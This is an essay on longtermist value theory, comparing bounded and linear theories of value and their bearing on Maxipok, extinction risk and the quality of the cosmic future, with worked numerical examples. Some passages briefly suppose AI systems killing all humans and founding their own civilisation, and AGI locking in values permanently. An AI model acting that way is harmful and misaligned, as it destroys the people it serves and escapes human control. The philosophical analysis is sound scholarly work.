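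Without a lower limit on value, bad futures no longer cluster near zero, and survival may be bad in expectation. The worst feasible use of 10²² star systems would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, so even a minuscule chance of that outcome outweighs all the good on the bounded theory. Someone with this view might want humanity to die out, contrary to Maxipok. She could avoid this conclusion by giving value a floor as well, but then she must accept that making an enormous hell ten times larger hardly matters. The formula *s* × (*b* + *l*·*f*) assumes that such futures are too unlikely or too limited in badness to dominate.

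MacAskill and Assadi's more general objection is that different groups may divide up space. If groups that use resources ideally control 30 per cent of the star systems and the rest achieve nothing, then *f* = 0.3, and other divisions give other values between 0 and 1. A small change in who holds territory at the time of settlement would change *f* slightly without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

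A defender of Dichotomy could point out that division among very many groups makes the total more predictable, but this gives no reason to believe that actions can't change the total. Suppose a million groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of using an equal share of the universe ideally, and otherwise waste it. The linear share will almost certainly be within 0.001 of 0.1, so the surviving futures cluster tightly. But a rule that raised each group's chance to 11 per cent would move the whole cluster to 0.11, which Dichotomy rules out for any action.

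Uncertainty about value also counts against Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi point out that averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one usually gives a spread-out one. The exception is when the best futures are far better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. They find no obvious way of comparing theories that would give this result for a theory on which value has a low ceiling.

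With *b* = *l* = 0.5, extinction is worth 0 and saturated futures range from 0.5 to 1. The mixture therefore keeps Dichotomy's large gap between failure and success, but the value of success varies continuously. If *l* were a thousandth of *b*, that variation would be trivial and Maxipok would be almost right. If *l* were much larger than *b*, the gap would hardly matter.

### Putting the mixture into the two kinds of impact

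For the mixture, with every surviving future saturated, MacAskill and Assadi's existential and trajectory impact become

existential impact = (change in *s*) × (*b* + *l* × old *f*)

trajectory impact = (new *s*) × *l* × (change in *f*)

The bounded weight *b* appears only in existential impact, so adding the bounded theory to the linear one always strengthens the case for survival without changing the value of improving quality.

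Forethought illustrates the scale of the two problems with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future a tenth as good as it could be, so *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. On the linear theory alone, perfect survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and perfect quality would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If *b* = *l* = 0.5, the expected value starts at 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. Perfect survival would raise it to 0.55, a gain of 0.11, and perfect quality would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.36. Perfect quality still adds more, but only about 3.3 times as much.

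Survival comes out ahead if (1 − *s*)(*b* + *l*·*f*) is greater than *s*·*l*·(1 − *f*), which simplifies to

*b*/*l* > (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *s*)

For these figures, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The table also covers the two more lopsided cases that Forethought gives.

| *s* | *f* | Quality's lead, linear theory alone | Quality's lead, equal weights | *b*/*l* above which survival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
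| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 times | 3.3 times | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 times | 17 times | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 times | 97 times | 98 |

These comparisons assume someone could solve each problem completely, which no grant will do. Comparing small improvements can give the opposite ranking. On the linear theory, adding one percentage point to *f* is worth eight times as much as adding one to *s*. But with equal weights, a point of survival is worth 0.0055 and a point of quality 0.004. A point of survival is worth more than a point of quality whenever *b* is more than 0.7 times *l*. An officer with equal weights should therefore think quality is the bigger problem overall but still prefer a grant that adds a point to survival over one that adds a point to quality.

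Her choice then depends on how much of each a grant can buy. Forethought thinks work on quality is more neglected but probably less tractable, and calls its lower tractability the strongest argument against giving it priority. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate on the question, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. One participant pointed out that many more people will help prevent extinction than will help improve the far future, which makes survival work easier but also less neglected. MacAskill multiplied the value the US government puts on a life, about $10 million, by the country's population. He inferred that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of everyone in the country dying. Others replied that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. That objection doesn't undermine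 his broader point, since hardly anyone is trying to get resources outside the solar system put to their best use.

Forethought gives another argument for quality, which it credits to Trammell. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably less well coordinated than most, so its future is likely to be worse than average. On the linear theory, if the rescued world has *f* = 0.05 instead of 0.1, saving it is worth half as much. With equal weights, its value falls only from 0.55 to 0.525, because a badly run cosmic civilisation still gets all of *b* if it contains enough good lives and little that is bad.

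### The Strong World Government case

In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but reduces civilisation's later value by 5 per cent. They think Maxipok does harm here because it recommends the worse option. On the linear theory they are right, because the future is worth 0.99*f* without the government and 0.95*f* with it.

The saturated bounded theory gives the opposite answer. A cosmic civilisation with 5 per cent fewer good things is still almost at the ceiling, so the government raises the expected bounded score from 0.99 to almost 1. On the mixture, the comparison is

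without the government: 0.99 × (*b* + *l*·*f*)

with the government: *b* + 0.95 × *l*·*f*

The government is worse only if 0.04 × *l*·*f* is greater than 0.01 × *b*, or *l*·*f* is greater than *b*/4. With equal weights, this means *f* must be above 0.25. If *f* is 0.1, accepting the government gives 0.5475 and refusing it gives 0.5445, so following Maxipok leads to the better option. Independent risks don't change which option is better, because they multiply both values by the same factor.

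A pessimist about quality should therefore be more willing than an optimist to accept the government. If *f* is low, 5 per cent of the linear value is a small loss, while the extra 1 per cent chance of *b* is worth as much as before.

The bounded theory's support for authoritarian control depends on how that control makes life worse. If it simply means fewer good things, the society's scale makes up for the loss. But if freedom is part of what makes any life good, a society without it might never come close to the ceiling, however large it was. If the government lowered the bounded score itself by 5 per cent, it would be the worse choice on both theories, because 0.95 is less than 0.99. On the bounded theory, a lasting loss of just over 1 per cent would be enough to make it the worse choice.

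MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international laws and treaties should expire unless governments renew them. Applying this to the world government could change the answer. Suppose the government removes the bioterrorism risk and then dissolves, but with some chance that it becomes permanent instead. A century of worse government is negligible beside the whole future, so the expected loss of quality is 5 per cent multiplied by that chance. If the chance is below one in five, the expected loss is below 1 per cent and even the linear theory favours the government, but it still rejects the government if the chance is higher.

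### Sorting real decisions

Rules for dividing up star systems beyond our own come closest to a pure quality choice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists them among the decisions that people could delay or steer. It also notes that nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the rules matter enormously for *f*. If they take effect only once civilisation is secure and spreading, they hardly change *s*. A temporary ban on settlement, which MacAskill and Assadi also suggest, is less clear-cut. Bostrom's figures imply that the delay itself loses almost no value, but if living on many worlds protects people from extinction, the ban also lowers *s* and is a mixed choice.

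A country or company that seized the resources inside the solar system could have a billion times as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth, and could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Rivals who saw this coming might go to war to prevent it. Choosing rules for these resources therefore mixes survival with quality, because the rules affect both the risk of catastrophe and who shapes the future afterwards.

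A choice about the legal standing of digital beings, conscious minds that run on computers, may or may not be a quality choice. Suppose such beings will live well under either of two legal codes, which differ only in how freely the beings may copy themselves or own property. If neither code affects survival, choosing between them is a quality choice. But suppose instead that one code treats digital beings as tools, and that under it most future minds are digital and suffer. The future may then be huge and score below zero, so the bounded theory is far from indifferent between the codes. Even if civilisation is certain to survive, this isn't a quality choice in the strict sense, because one of the possible outcomes doesn't saturate the bounded theory.

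Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, could make some decisions permanent. MacAskill and Assadi use the term *lock-in* for when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The timing of AGI is a mixed choice. Slower development would give people more time to reflect on their values, which could raise *f*. Slower development could also raise *s* by leaving more time to make the technology safe, or lower *s* by prolonging exposure to other dangers. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that many of the actions it considers carry risks, such as furthering an international arms race.

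The goals that people give to AGI are harder to classify, because it isn't obvious what counts as survival. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill distinguishes human extinction from total extinction, the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. AI systems that killed everyone and then built their own civilisation would cause only human extinction. If that civilisation had no conscious members, as one participant expects, it would probably score 0 on both theories, and preventing it would be a survival choice. MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that many AIs would be conscious if AI took over. If they also lived well, even a very wasteful AI civilisation would saturate the bounded theory, and only the linear theory would distinguish it from a human one.

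That result is disturbing for anyone who reads these scores as a complete guide to action. Killing eight billion people barely changes the bounded value of a universe with 10³³ inhabitants, and their lives also have almost no weight under the linear theory. The scores rank futures by value and leave out rights and whatever living people owe one another.

### Do pure quality choices exist?

Very few decisions made today affect only quality. When a participant in Tremlett's symposium asked what people would do differently if quality mattered more than extinction, another found it surprisingly hard to give important examples. Managing the arrival of very capable AI more wisely helps with both. He did find some minor differences, such as that work on the rights of digital minds looks better if quality matters more, while work on asteroids and supervolcanoes looks worse.

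The objection is right that such choices are rare, but it doesn't follow that the linear theory seldom decides. An action that changes survival slightly and quality a lot may be ranked the same way as a pure quality choice, and the two impacts show how small the change in survival must be. With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and equal weights, as before, the mixture favours a proposal that raises *f* to 0.11 if the chance of survival, *s*, falls by less than about 0.7 percentage points. The linear theory alone would favour it up to a fall of about 7.3 points. For falls between these figures, the bounded theory changes the answer from yes to no.

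The officer also needn't prove that a proposal has no effect on survival. Suppose she thinks her choice between two drafts could raise or lower *s* by a whole point, but has no reason to expect one more than the other. If these possibilities are independent of quality, they cancel out in expected value. They no longer cancel if she has a reason to expect even a small change in one direction, for instance because one draft is slightly more likely to provoke a war.

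Pure quality choices may become more common later. Once people live around thousands of stars and no single disaster could reach them all, most decisions about how to use resources would barely affect survival. For now, the clearest examples of pure quality choices are attempts to influence those later decisions, which work only if the influence lasts.

### Whether effects on quality last

*Past and future trajectory changes* includes stickiness in its definition of a trajectory change, so a change must persist to count. Extinction clearly meets this requirement, but in Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worries that efforts to improve values and institutions may not. Later generations can repeal laws and abandon ideals, so an improvement made now may disappear over millions of years unless something locks it in.

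Suppose a change in quality lasts with probability *q* and otherwise has no long-run effect. Its trajectory impact is then multiplied by *q*. In the example with equal weights, perfect quality adds 0.36 × *q*, which exceeds the 0.11 from perfect survival only if *q* is above about 0.31. On the linear theory alone, *q* only has to be above 1/36, or about 0.03. Someone who gives the bounded theory substantial weight therefore has to be much more confident that changes in quality will last before she puts quality first.

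MacAskill and Assadi give two main mechanisms. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an original version to check whether their goals have drifted. Space settlement could have a similar effect if defenders have a large enough advantage. Star systems are far apart and hard to target, and their owners could surround them with protective dust or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wants. Whoever first claimed a system could then keep control of it and preserve its values.

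Earlier events could matter by affecting these later ones. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive while he is still in power and make his rule permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds other developments that could fix the future's course, including the first immortal beings and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways.

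None of this guarantees permanence. Even an AGI with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change how it understands the concepts in those goals. Backups protect less well against a new interpretation of an old constitution than against corrupted code. Rational agents also have reason to act at random in certain situations, and if the AGI does so, chance could eventually move a society out of a state that looked permanent.

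MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In the symposium, MacAskill calls it quite a bit more likely, while Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says he isn't very confident such events will occur. Lock-in could be more likely than extinction and still be unlikely, since MacAskill puts the chance of irreversible total extinction this century at 1 to 5 per cent. If *q* were only that high, survival would come first at equal weights, and *q* would be close to the 3 per cent threshold for the linear theory alone. The case for quality therefore depends on lock-in being much more likely than that.

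Mogensen adds that survival also has to last. Escaping extinction this century achieves little for the far future if the same danger returns every century, so the long-term case for survival assumes that the risk will eventually fall. The case for quality also assumes this, because civilisation has to survive long enough to reach the better future. A low chance of surviving later centuries reduces both impacts by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Only the case for quality also requires values and institutions to persist.

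MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone convinced that only extinction has lasting effects shouldn't follow Maxipok. On her view, even a worldwide tyranny would fade in time, so she should maximise the chance that civilisation survives in any form. She would then have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover that left a civilisation behind.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders of Maxipok object that MacAskill and Assadi have refuted a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether it gives good answers more often than the other rules people might actually follow, not by whether it is true. One case like Strong World Government cannot show that Maxipok fails this test. And the existence of a better action doesn't help a person who has no reliable way of finding it.

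This is a fair criticism of how much the counterexample proves, and it also sets a test for the alternative. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on *grand challenges*, events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a decision that affects only survival meets this standard if it changes *s* by 0.08 percentage points, whichever theory is right. A decision that affects only quality must change *f* by 0.01 percentage points on the linear theory and by 0.11 on the equally weighted mixture. Judging whether a treaty would change the use of the universe by a tenth of a percentage point is at least as hard as judging whether it would prevent a war.

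Some defenders also offer a weaker form of Dichotomy. They suspect that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the possible value. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, which people following Maxipok would already try to avoid. The argument works best on the linear theory. With equal weights, a fall in *f* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the value of a saturated future from 1 to 0.55, a severe loss that still leaves more than half the value. For a person who uses the mixture, many of these lock-ins would be bad outcomes that Maxipok doesn't cover.

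Maxipok has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the theory of value. Governments that disagree about nearly everything can still agree not to end the world, whereas locking in better values would require some of them to accept a future they oppose. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom proposes a goal that might attract similar agreement, that of a civilisation able to resolve moral uncertainty well where it can and find acceptable compromises where it can't. Forethought's similar idea, *viatopia*, is a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, plausibly one with very low existential risk, many moral views and most options still open. Moving towards it would be a mixed choice that raises both *s* and *f*, so the officer could support it without first deciding how much weight to give each theory.

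## Bounded theories that still rank cosmic futures

The foundation officer could leave the choice between her two drafts to the linear theory only because both led to futures almost at the bounded theory's ceiling. Whether a future is that close to the ceiling depends on what the ceiling limits. It might limit the value of the whole universe or only of humanity's part in it. It might apply to happiness minus suffering, to each of them separately, to the number of people, or to each kind of experience. On some of these theories, two cosmic futures can differ in value almost as much as extinction and the best feasible future do.

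### A ceiling on the whole universe

Theories of value usually rank whole worlds, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural ceiling is one on the value of everything that exists. Let *W* be the amount of good living elsewhere in the universe, *x* the amount humanity adds, and *X* the amount in the best feasible future. If a curve *g* turns the universe's total into value, humanity's future scores

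*B* = [*g*(*W* + *x*) − *g*(*W*)] / [*g*(*W* + *X*) − *g*(*W*)]

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that *x* is tiny compared with *W*, and that a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose we use the slow curve from earlier, *g*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 0.25), and the rest of the universe contains 100 times as much good living as the best feasible future. A future with *f* = 0.1 then scores 0.101, and one with *f* = 0.6 scores 0.602. The bounded theory still distinguishes clearly between the officer's drafts, but it gives them nearly the same scores as the linear theory, so the mixture is close to (*b* + *l*)·*f*.

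This does not change the ranking of her drafts, but it weakens the case for survival. Common-sense utopia's score falls from 0.8 to about 10⁻²², and a badly run cosmic civilisation no longer receives nearly all of *b*. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, quality's lead over survival returns to a factor of 36, whatever the weights.

The argument depends on a well-populated universe. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate the *background population*, meaning everyone whose life stays the same whatever we choose. They are confident only about Earth's past. If at least 10¹¹ mammals were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Both figures are far larger than the present human population, but negligible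 beside a civilisation with 10³³ people alive at once.

Only aliens could make the background large enough. Astronomers have not detected positive curvature of space, which implies that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the part humanity could reach. Tarsney and Thomas expect that if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it is out of reach. They call the existence of alien civilisations entirely speculative.

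That uncertainty weakens the argument more than it might seem to. Before rescaling, the difference between *f* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.6 on the slow curve is worth 2.1 × 10⁻²² if humanity is alone, but only 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ in the crowded universe. Someone who maximises expected value on this theory should therefore give the empty universe about 170,000 times as much weight as the crowded one, relative to their probabilities. Even if she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that humanity is alone, her decisions depend mainly on that case, in which a cosmic future saturates the theory.

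The shape of the curve matters too. On the exponential curve, where each star system closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling, aliens shrink every difference humanity can make by the same factor, and rescaling cancels that factor. Common-sense utopia still scores 0.8 and both drafts still score almost 1. A ceiling on the whole universe therefore produces linear rankings only if the curve straightens out and the universe is almost certainly full, or if the ceiling is so high that even the best feasible future barely approaches it. With a ceiling that high, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing by comparison, which defeats the usual reason for having a ceiling.

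### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

A theory can keep common-sense utopia at 0.8 regardless of aliens by bounding only the difference humanity makes, so that *B* = *g*(*x*). The saturation argument depends on this kind of ceiling. The main problem with such a theory is that it can rank one gamble above another that is better for the universe by any ordinary standard.

Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain nothing or ten utopias' worth of good living. One policy adds 11 utopias' worth in either case, for a total of 11 or 21. Another adds 22 if the rest is empty and 2 if it isn't, for a total of 22 or 12. The second policy's even chance of 12 or 22 is clearly better than the first's even chance of 11 or 21. But on the slow curve, the first scores 0.98 and the second only 0.94, because the theory penalises the chance of making a small difference. Philosophers call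 this a violation of *stochastic dominance*, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count it as a major problem. It is hard to defend in a theory meant to measure how good things are, since the universe doesn't benefit from humanity's contribution being steady.

### Goods and bads under separate ceilings

Accepting a low ceiling on humanity's contribution still leaves open how to combine happiness and misery. A theory can subtract bads from goods and then apply the curve, which is *joint aggregation*, or apply the curve to each and then add the results, which is *separate aggregation*:

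joint: *B* = *v*(goods − bads)

separate: *B* = *v*(goods) + *v*(−bads)

Suppose *v* is the slow curve for goods and its mirror image for bads. A future with ten star systems of good lives and one of misery scores 0.97 on joint aggregation, but only 0.98 − 0.8 = 0.18 on separate aggregation. A future with five good systems and no misery scores 0.95 on both. The future with misery therefore ranks higher on joint aggregation but lower on separate aggregation.

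Joint and separate aggregation give very different results at cosmic scale. A universe-wide civilisation in which one part in 10²² is bad contains one star system's worth of misery. Its score is still almost 1 on joint aggregation, but on separate aggregation the goods contribute almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.8, leaving about 0.2. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out more generally that this one system of misery removes at least half the achievable value if common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling and the theory treats goods and bads symmetrically.

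This can reverse the officer's ranking. Suppose the draft that leads to *f* = 0.6 also leaves one star system in misery, while the draft that leads to *f* = 0.1 leaves none. The first draft scores 0.5 higher than the second on the linear theory, but 0.8 lower on separate aggregation. If the two theories have equal weight, the first draft is worth 0.4 and the second 0.55. The first is worth more only if *l* is more than 1.6 times *b*.

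But few realistic cosmic futures would have so little misery. If one part in a billion is bad, the misery fills 10¹³ star systems and cancels almost all the value of the goods, as it also does at one part in a million. In a footnote to the essay, Forethought gives the general result that, with large amounts of both goods and bads, the score approaches the sum of the ceiling and the floor. On a symmetric theory this sum is zero, so these futures tie with one another and with extinction. The linear theory again decides between them, but *b* now adds nothing to the case for survival. On a theory without a floor on badness, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, the amount of misery would matter so much that this theory could outweigh the linear one.

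Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural method, but it has odd implications for growth. Suppose the bads in a common-sense utopia amount to a hundred-thousandth of the goods, perhaps a few headaches and disappointments in each happy life. One such utopia scores just under 0.8. The score peaks at about 79 copies and falls to about 0 at ten thousand billion billion. Every copy after the peak makes the future worse, even though the people in it live just as well as everyone else. A defender could count only whole lives as good or bad, so that a headache in a happy life would not count. The score would then depend on how many people had lives not worth living.

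Joint aggregation has a different flaw, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale-tipping*. If half of a vast civilisation is good and the other half equally bad, it scores 0. Adding one common-sense utopia raises the score to 0.8. It seems wrong that a single star system could make up for billions of galaxies of suffering, but this would rarely affect a decision, since goods and bads on that scale would almost never balance to within a few star systems. The officer has more reason to worry about a draft under which misery might clearly outweigh happiness, because that outcome would score close to −1.

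### Average wellbeing in a vast population

Some philosophers put the ceiling on the value of population size. On a *variable-value* theory,

*B* = average wellbeing × *h*(number of people)

where *h* rises towards a limit. The average theory is the simpler case in which *h* is constant. At cosmic scale size is saturated on both, but average wellbeing isn't.

Suppose a crowded future has 10³³ people with wellbeing 10, and a spacious one has 10³² people with wellbeing 40. If the best feasible average is 100, the variable-value theory scores the crowded future 0.1 and the spacious one 0.4. If the best feasible total is 2 × 10³⁴, the linear theory scores them 0.5 and 0.2. The futures tie when the two theories have equal weight, so a small change in credence would settle the choice. The linear theory can outweigh the variable-value theory here, even though the variable-value theory gives the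 two futures very different scores. Those scores would be nearly equal if the futures differed only in how many star systems people lived in, with everyone equally well off.

So far the example has ignored everyone outside these two futures, and counting them can change the average theory's ranking. Adding *n* people with average wellbeing *m* to a background of *N* people with average *c* raises the overall average by

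*n* × (*m* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on *n* × (*m* − *c*). This is the ranking given by a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that both the average theory and variable-value theories converge on it as the background grows, and they calculate how large a background is sufficient for the average theory. If the background average is 0, the average theory ranks the crowded future higher once the background exceeds 5 × 10³² people. Earth's past animals are too few by a factor of a trillion, but a few large alien civilisations would be enough.

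Convergence doesn't guarantee agreement with total utilitarianism, because the critical level depends on how well the aliens live. If their average wellbeing is 20, the average theory counts each person in the crowded future as a loss and ranks that future below extinction. Tarsney and Thomas think the background average is probably close to zero, and perhaps negative, if the background consists mostly of small animals. If it consists mostly of advanced civilisations, they say the average can't be predicted with any confidence.

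Including Earth's animals in the background population does make a difference for smaller futures. Tarsney and Thomas compare a present generation of ten billion people at wellbeing 1 with a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at wellbeing 2, assuming a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and an average background wellbeing of 0. With no background population, on the average theory, a one in a billion cut in that risk is worth two billionths of a unit of wellbeing for each person alive today. With a background population of 10²⁰, the same cut is worth 0.02 units for each person, or 2 per cent of their wellbeing.

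A defender of the average theory could exclude the background by counting only people our actions might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can put two people with the same values in conflict. Suppose a planner today must create either someone with wellbeing 0, who will die before a later planner acts, or someone with wellbeing −1, who will still be alive then. The later planner will create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at 0 has already died, the later planner ignores them and creates the one at 6, so the average over everyone is 3. If the person at −1 is alive, the later planner creates three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Today's planner foresees this and creates the person at −1, although both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

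Counting everyone has its own problems. In a population of a thousand people at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 99.9, while adding a hundred people at 50 lowers it to 95.5. The average theory therefore ranks creating one miserable person above creating a hundred happy ones. Tarsney and Thomas find implications like this nearly as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

They also study theories that take inequality into account. Many of these converge on *prioritarianism*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing but gives more weight to gains for the worse off. An exception is geometric rank discounting, which sorts people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's wellbeing by a steadily shrinking weight. If each weight is 99 per cent of the one before, the worst-off thousand people have more than 99.99 per cent of the total weight. This theory would therefore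 rank two cosmic futures almost entirely by the wellbeing of the thousand worst-off people in each. In a large enough population, it also ranks sparing one badly off person a loss of one unit of wellbeing above giving a better-off person 900 units.

### A ceiling for each kind of experience

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill's draft of work he is doing with Tarsney, sets out a theory in which variety also matters to value. He starts from a problem with most theories of population ethics, which rank a universe of identical copies of the best life above an equally large universe of different lives that are nearly as good. They do so because they accept that making people better off improves a world and that only the number of people at each level of wellbeing matters. On the first principle, raising everyone in the varied universe to the level of the best-off person is an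 improvement. On the second, then replacing them all with copies of that person makes no difference.

The saturation view gives each type of experience its own ceiling. In simplified form,

*B* = sum over all types of *C* × φ(*I*)

*C* is the most value a type can contribute, and *I* is the total wellbeing from experiences of that type and similar ones. The curve φ rises from 0 towards 1, so near-copies add less and less. The theory subtracts a matching sum for misery.

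MacAskill's small model has nine types in a three-by-three grid, with φ(*I*) = *I*/(*I* + 1). Each intense experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonals. If a civilisation puts 60 units of wellbeing into the top-middle type, six cells get 10 units each, and the score is 6 × 10/11, or about 5.5. If it splits the 60 units equally between the top-middle and bottom-middle types, the score rises to 7.7. A civilisation with only the top-middle type can never reach 6, however many copies it makes, while one with both types can approach 9.

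The full theory would need a much bigger grid. MacAskill suggests that approaching the ceiling might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so a single type could contribute almost nothing. Suppose the officer's *f* = 0.6 draft leads to endless copies of one blissful experience, while her *f* = 0.1 draft leads to nearly every kind of good experience in abundance. The saturation view scores the copies close to 0 and the varied future close to 1. With equal weights, the mixture gives the copies about 0.3 and the varied future about 0.55. The copies rank higher only if *l* is more than about twice *b*. Replying to readers' comments in a later post, *The Saturation View*, MacAskill adds that even a joyful and very diverse future could get only a small fraction of the possible value if its diversity were all human-inspired.

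On other assumptions, the saturation view comes close to total utilitarianism. MacAskill prefers a φ that stays almost linear until there are vast numbers of near-copies. In his illustration, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to get halfway to a type's ceiling. A population of 10³³ would reach that number only if everyone had the same kind of experience a thousand times. Below such numbers, the theory mostly adds up wellbeing and agrees with the linear theory.

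An infinite universe would have the opposite effect. If it is varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so nothing humanity does could add value. A reader makes this objection in the comments on MacAskill's post, and Forethought's draft concedes that we may well live in such a world. MacAskill leans towards a version in which further experiences still add infinitesimal amounts of value. The theory would then rank the drafts, but any linear theory with a positive weight would outweigh it. *b* would give survival no support either, since extinction would remove only an infinitesimal amount of value.

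Philosophers disagree about whether variety has value in itself. MacAskill asks whether you would rather relive your best moment forever or have many different wonderful experiences, even if you could never get bored. He thinks most people would choose variety, and that impartial ethics should treat different lives much as a person treats different parts of one life. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from copies of the same life to a variety of lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond their benefit to people, but this only helps with readers who already accept such values.

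Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* gives a different reason why variety matters. Drawing on John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", it argues that people learn what is worth valuing by living in different ways, so variety is a condition for discovering value rather than an end in itself. On this account, two finished futures with equally good lives could be equally valuable even if one were far less varied. A score with a ceiling on total wellbeing would then saturate as before. But the institute also denies that a theorist can calculate how good a future is from a map of experiences, and that criticism applies equally to linear and bounded scores.

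Unlike a curve that is simply assumed to level off, the saturation view explains why value might have a ceiling. Suppose someone offers you ten times as much wellbeing in exchange for a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². MacAskill's theory gives a principled reason to stop once another tenfold increase would mostly add copies of what already exists in abundance.

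### Which bounded theories drop out

The saturation argument works best for a theory that subtracts bads from goods, puts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution to the result, and depends only on the total after the ceiling is applied. Misery must also be very unlikely to outweigh happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard such theories as a narrow and rather implausible group, because of scale-tipping and the violation of stochastic dominance. Those are serious problems, but rival theories have implications that are no easier to believe, such as that a happy civilisation should stop at 79 star systems, or that creating one miserable person can be better than creating a hundred happy ones.

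Intuitions about common-sense utopia don't settle which bounded theory to accept. The utopia's people are very happy, suffer little and belong to many different cultures, so a score of 0.8 is compatible with joint or separate aggregation and with a theory based on average wellbeing. That score fits poorly with the full saturation view, on which a hundred billion people could cover only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences. Someone who finds the utopia nearly ideal therefore has a reason to favor a low upper bound on value, but this alone is no reason to think that two cosmic futures would both be close to that bound.

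She can be unsure about this too, and give each bounded theory its own term in the mixture. Suppose the officer has credence 0.6 in a theory that saturates, 0.25 in the linear theory and 0.15 in the saturation view, and all three give equal weight to the distance from extinction to the best feasible future. In the choice between endless copies and a varied future, the linear theory contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in favour of the copies and the saturation view contributes about 0.15 against them, so the varied future wins. Her 0.6 credence in the theory that saturates doesn't affect the result, but her much smaller credence in the saturation view, which is bounded but doesn't saturate, is enough to outweigh the linear theory.

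## How much say each theory gets

The officer backed the varied future over the endless copies because she assumed that the distance from extinction to the best feasible future counts equally on all her theories. If it counted twice as much on the linear theory, that theory would contribute 0.25 in favour of the copies, against 0.15 from the saturation view, and she would back the copies instead. Her credences don't determine which exchange rate she should use. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that a person can give some credence to two theories without being committed to a rate between them, because moral theories rarely specify how their units compare with those of other theories.

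### Four ways to set the exchange rate

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several rules for setting the rate, using a linear theory and two bounded ones. Both bounded theories have the same ceiling and subtract bads from goods before applying it, but only one has a floor. Their illustrative scores follow, with −10,000 standing for any very large negative number.

| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
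|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest rule, which the officer has been using, treats the distance from extinction to the best feasible future as equal across theories. With a third of her credence in each theory, she would value a guaranteed common-sense utopia at about 0.53.

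A second rule rescales the theories so that the distance from the worst feasible future to the best is the same on each. Before rescaling, that distance is 2 on both the linear theory and the theory with a floor, so their relative weights stay the same. It is 10,001 on the theory without a floor, so the rule shrinks every difference on that theory by a factor of about 5,000 relative to the other two.

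Under variance normalisation, the officer takes a probability distribution over futures and rescales the theories until their scores have the same standard deviation. Suppose she gives extinction a probability of 20 per cent, a cosmic future with *f* = 0.1 a probability of 70 per cent, and the best feasible future a probability of 10 per cent. The standard deviation is 0.4 on a saturated bounded theory and 0.28 on the linear one, so the distance from extinction to the best future counts about 1.4 times as much on the linear theory. If the best future has a probability of only 1 per cent, and the other surviving futures have *f* = 0.01, it counts about 4 times as much. The rarer the best futures are, the more tightly the linear scores cluster near zero, and the more the rule scales them up.

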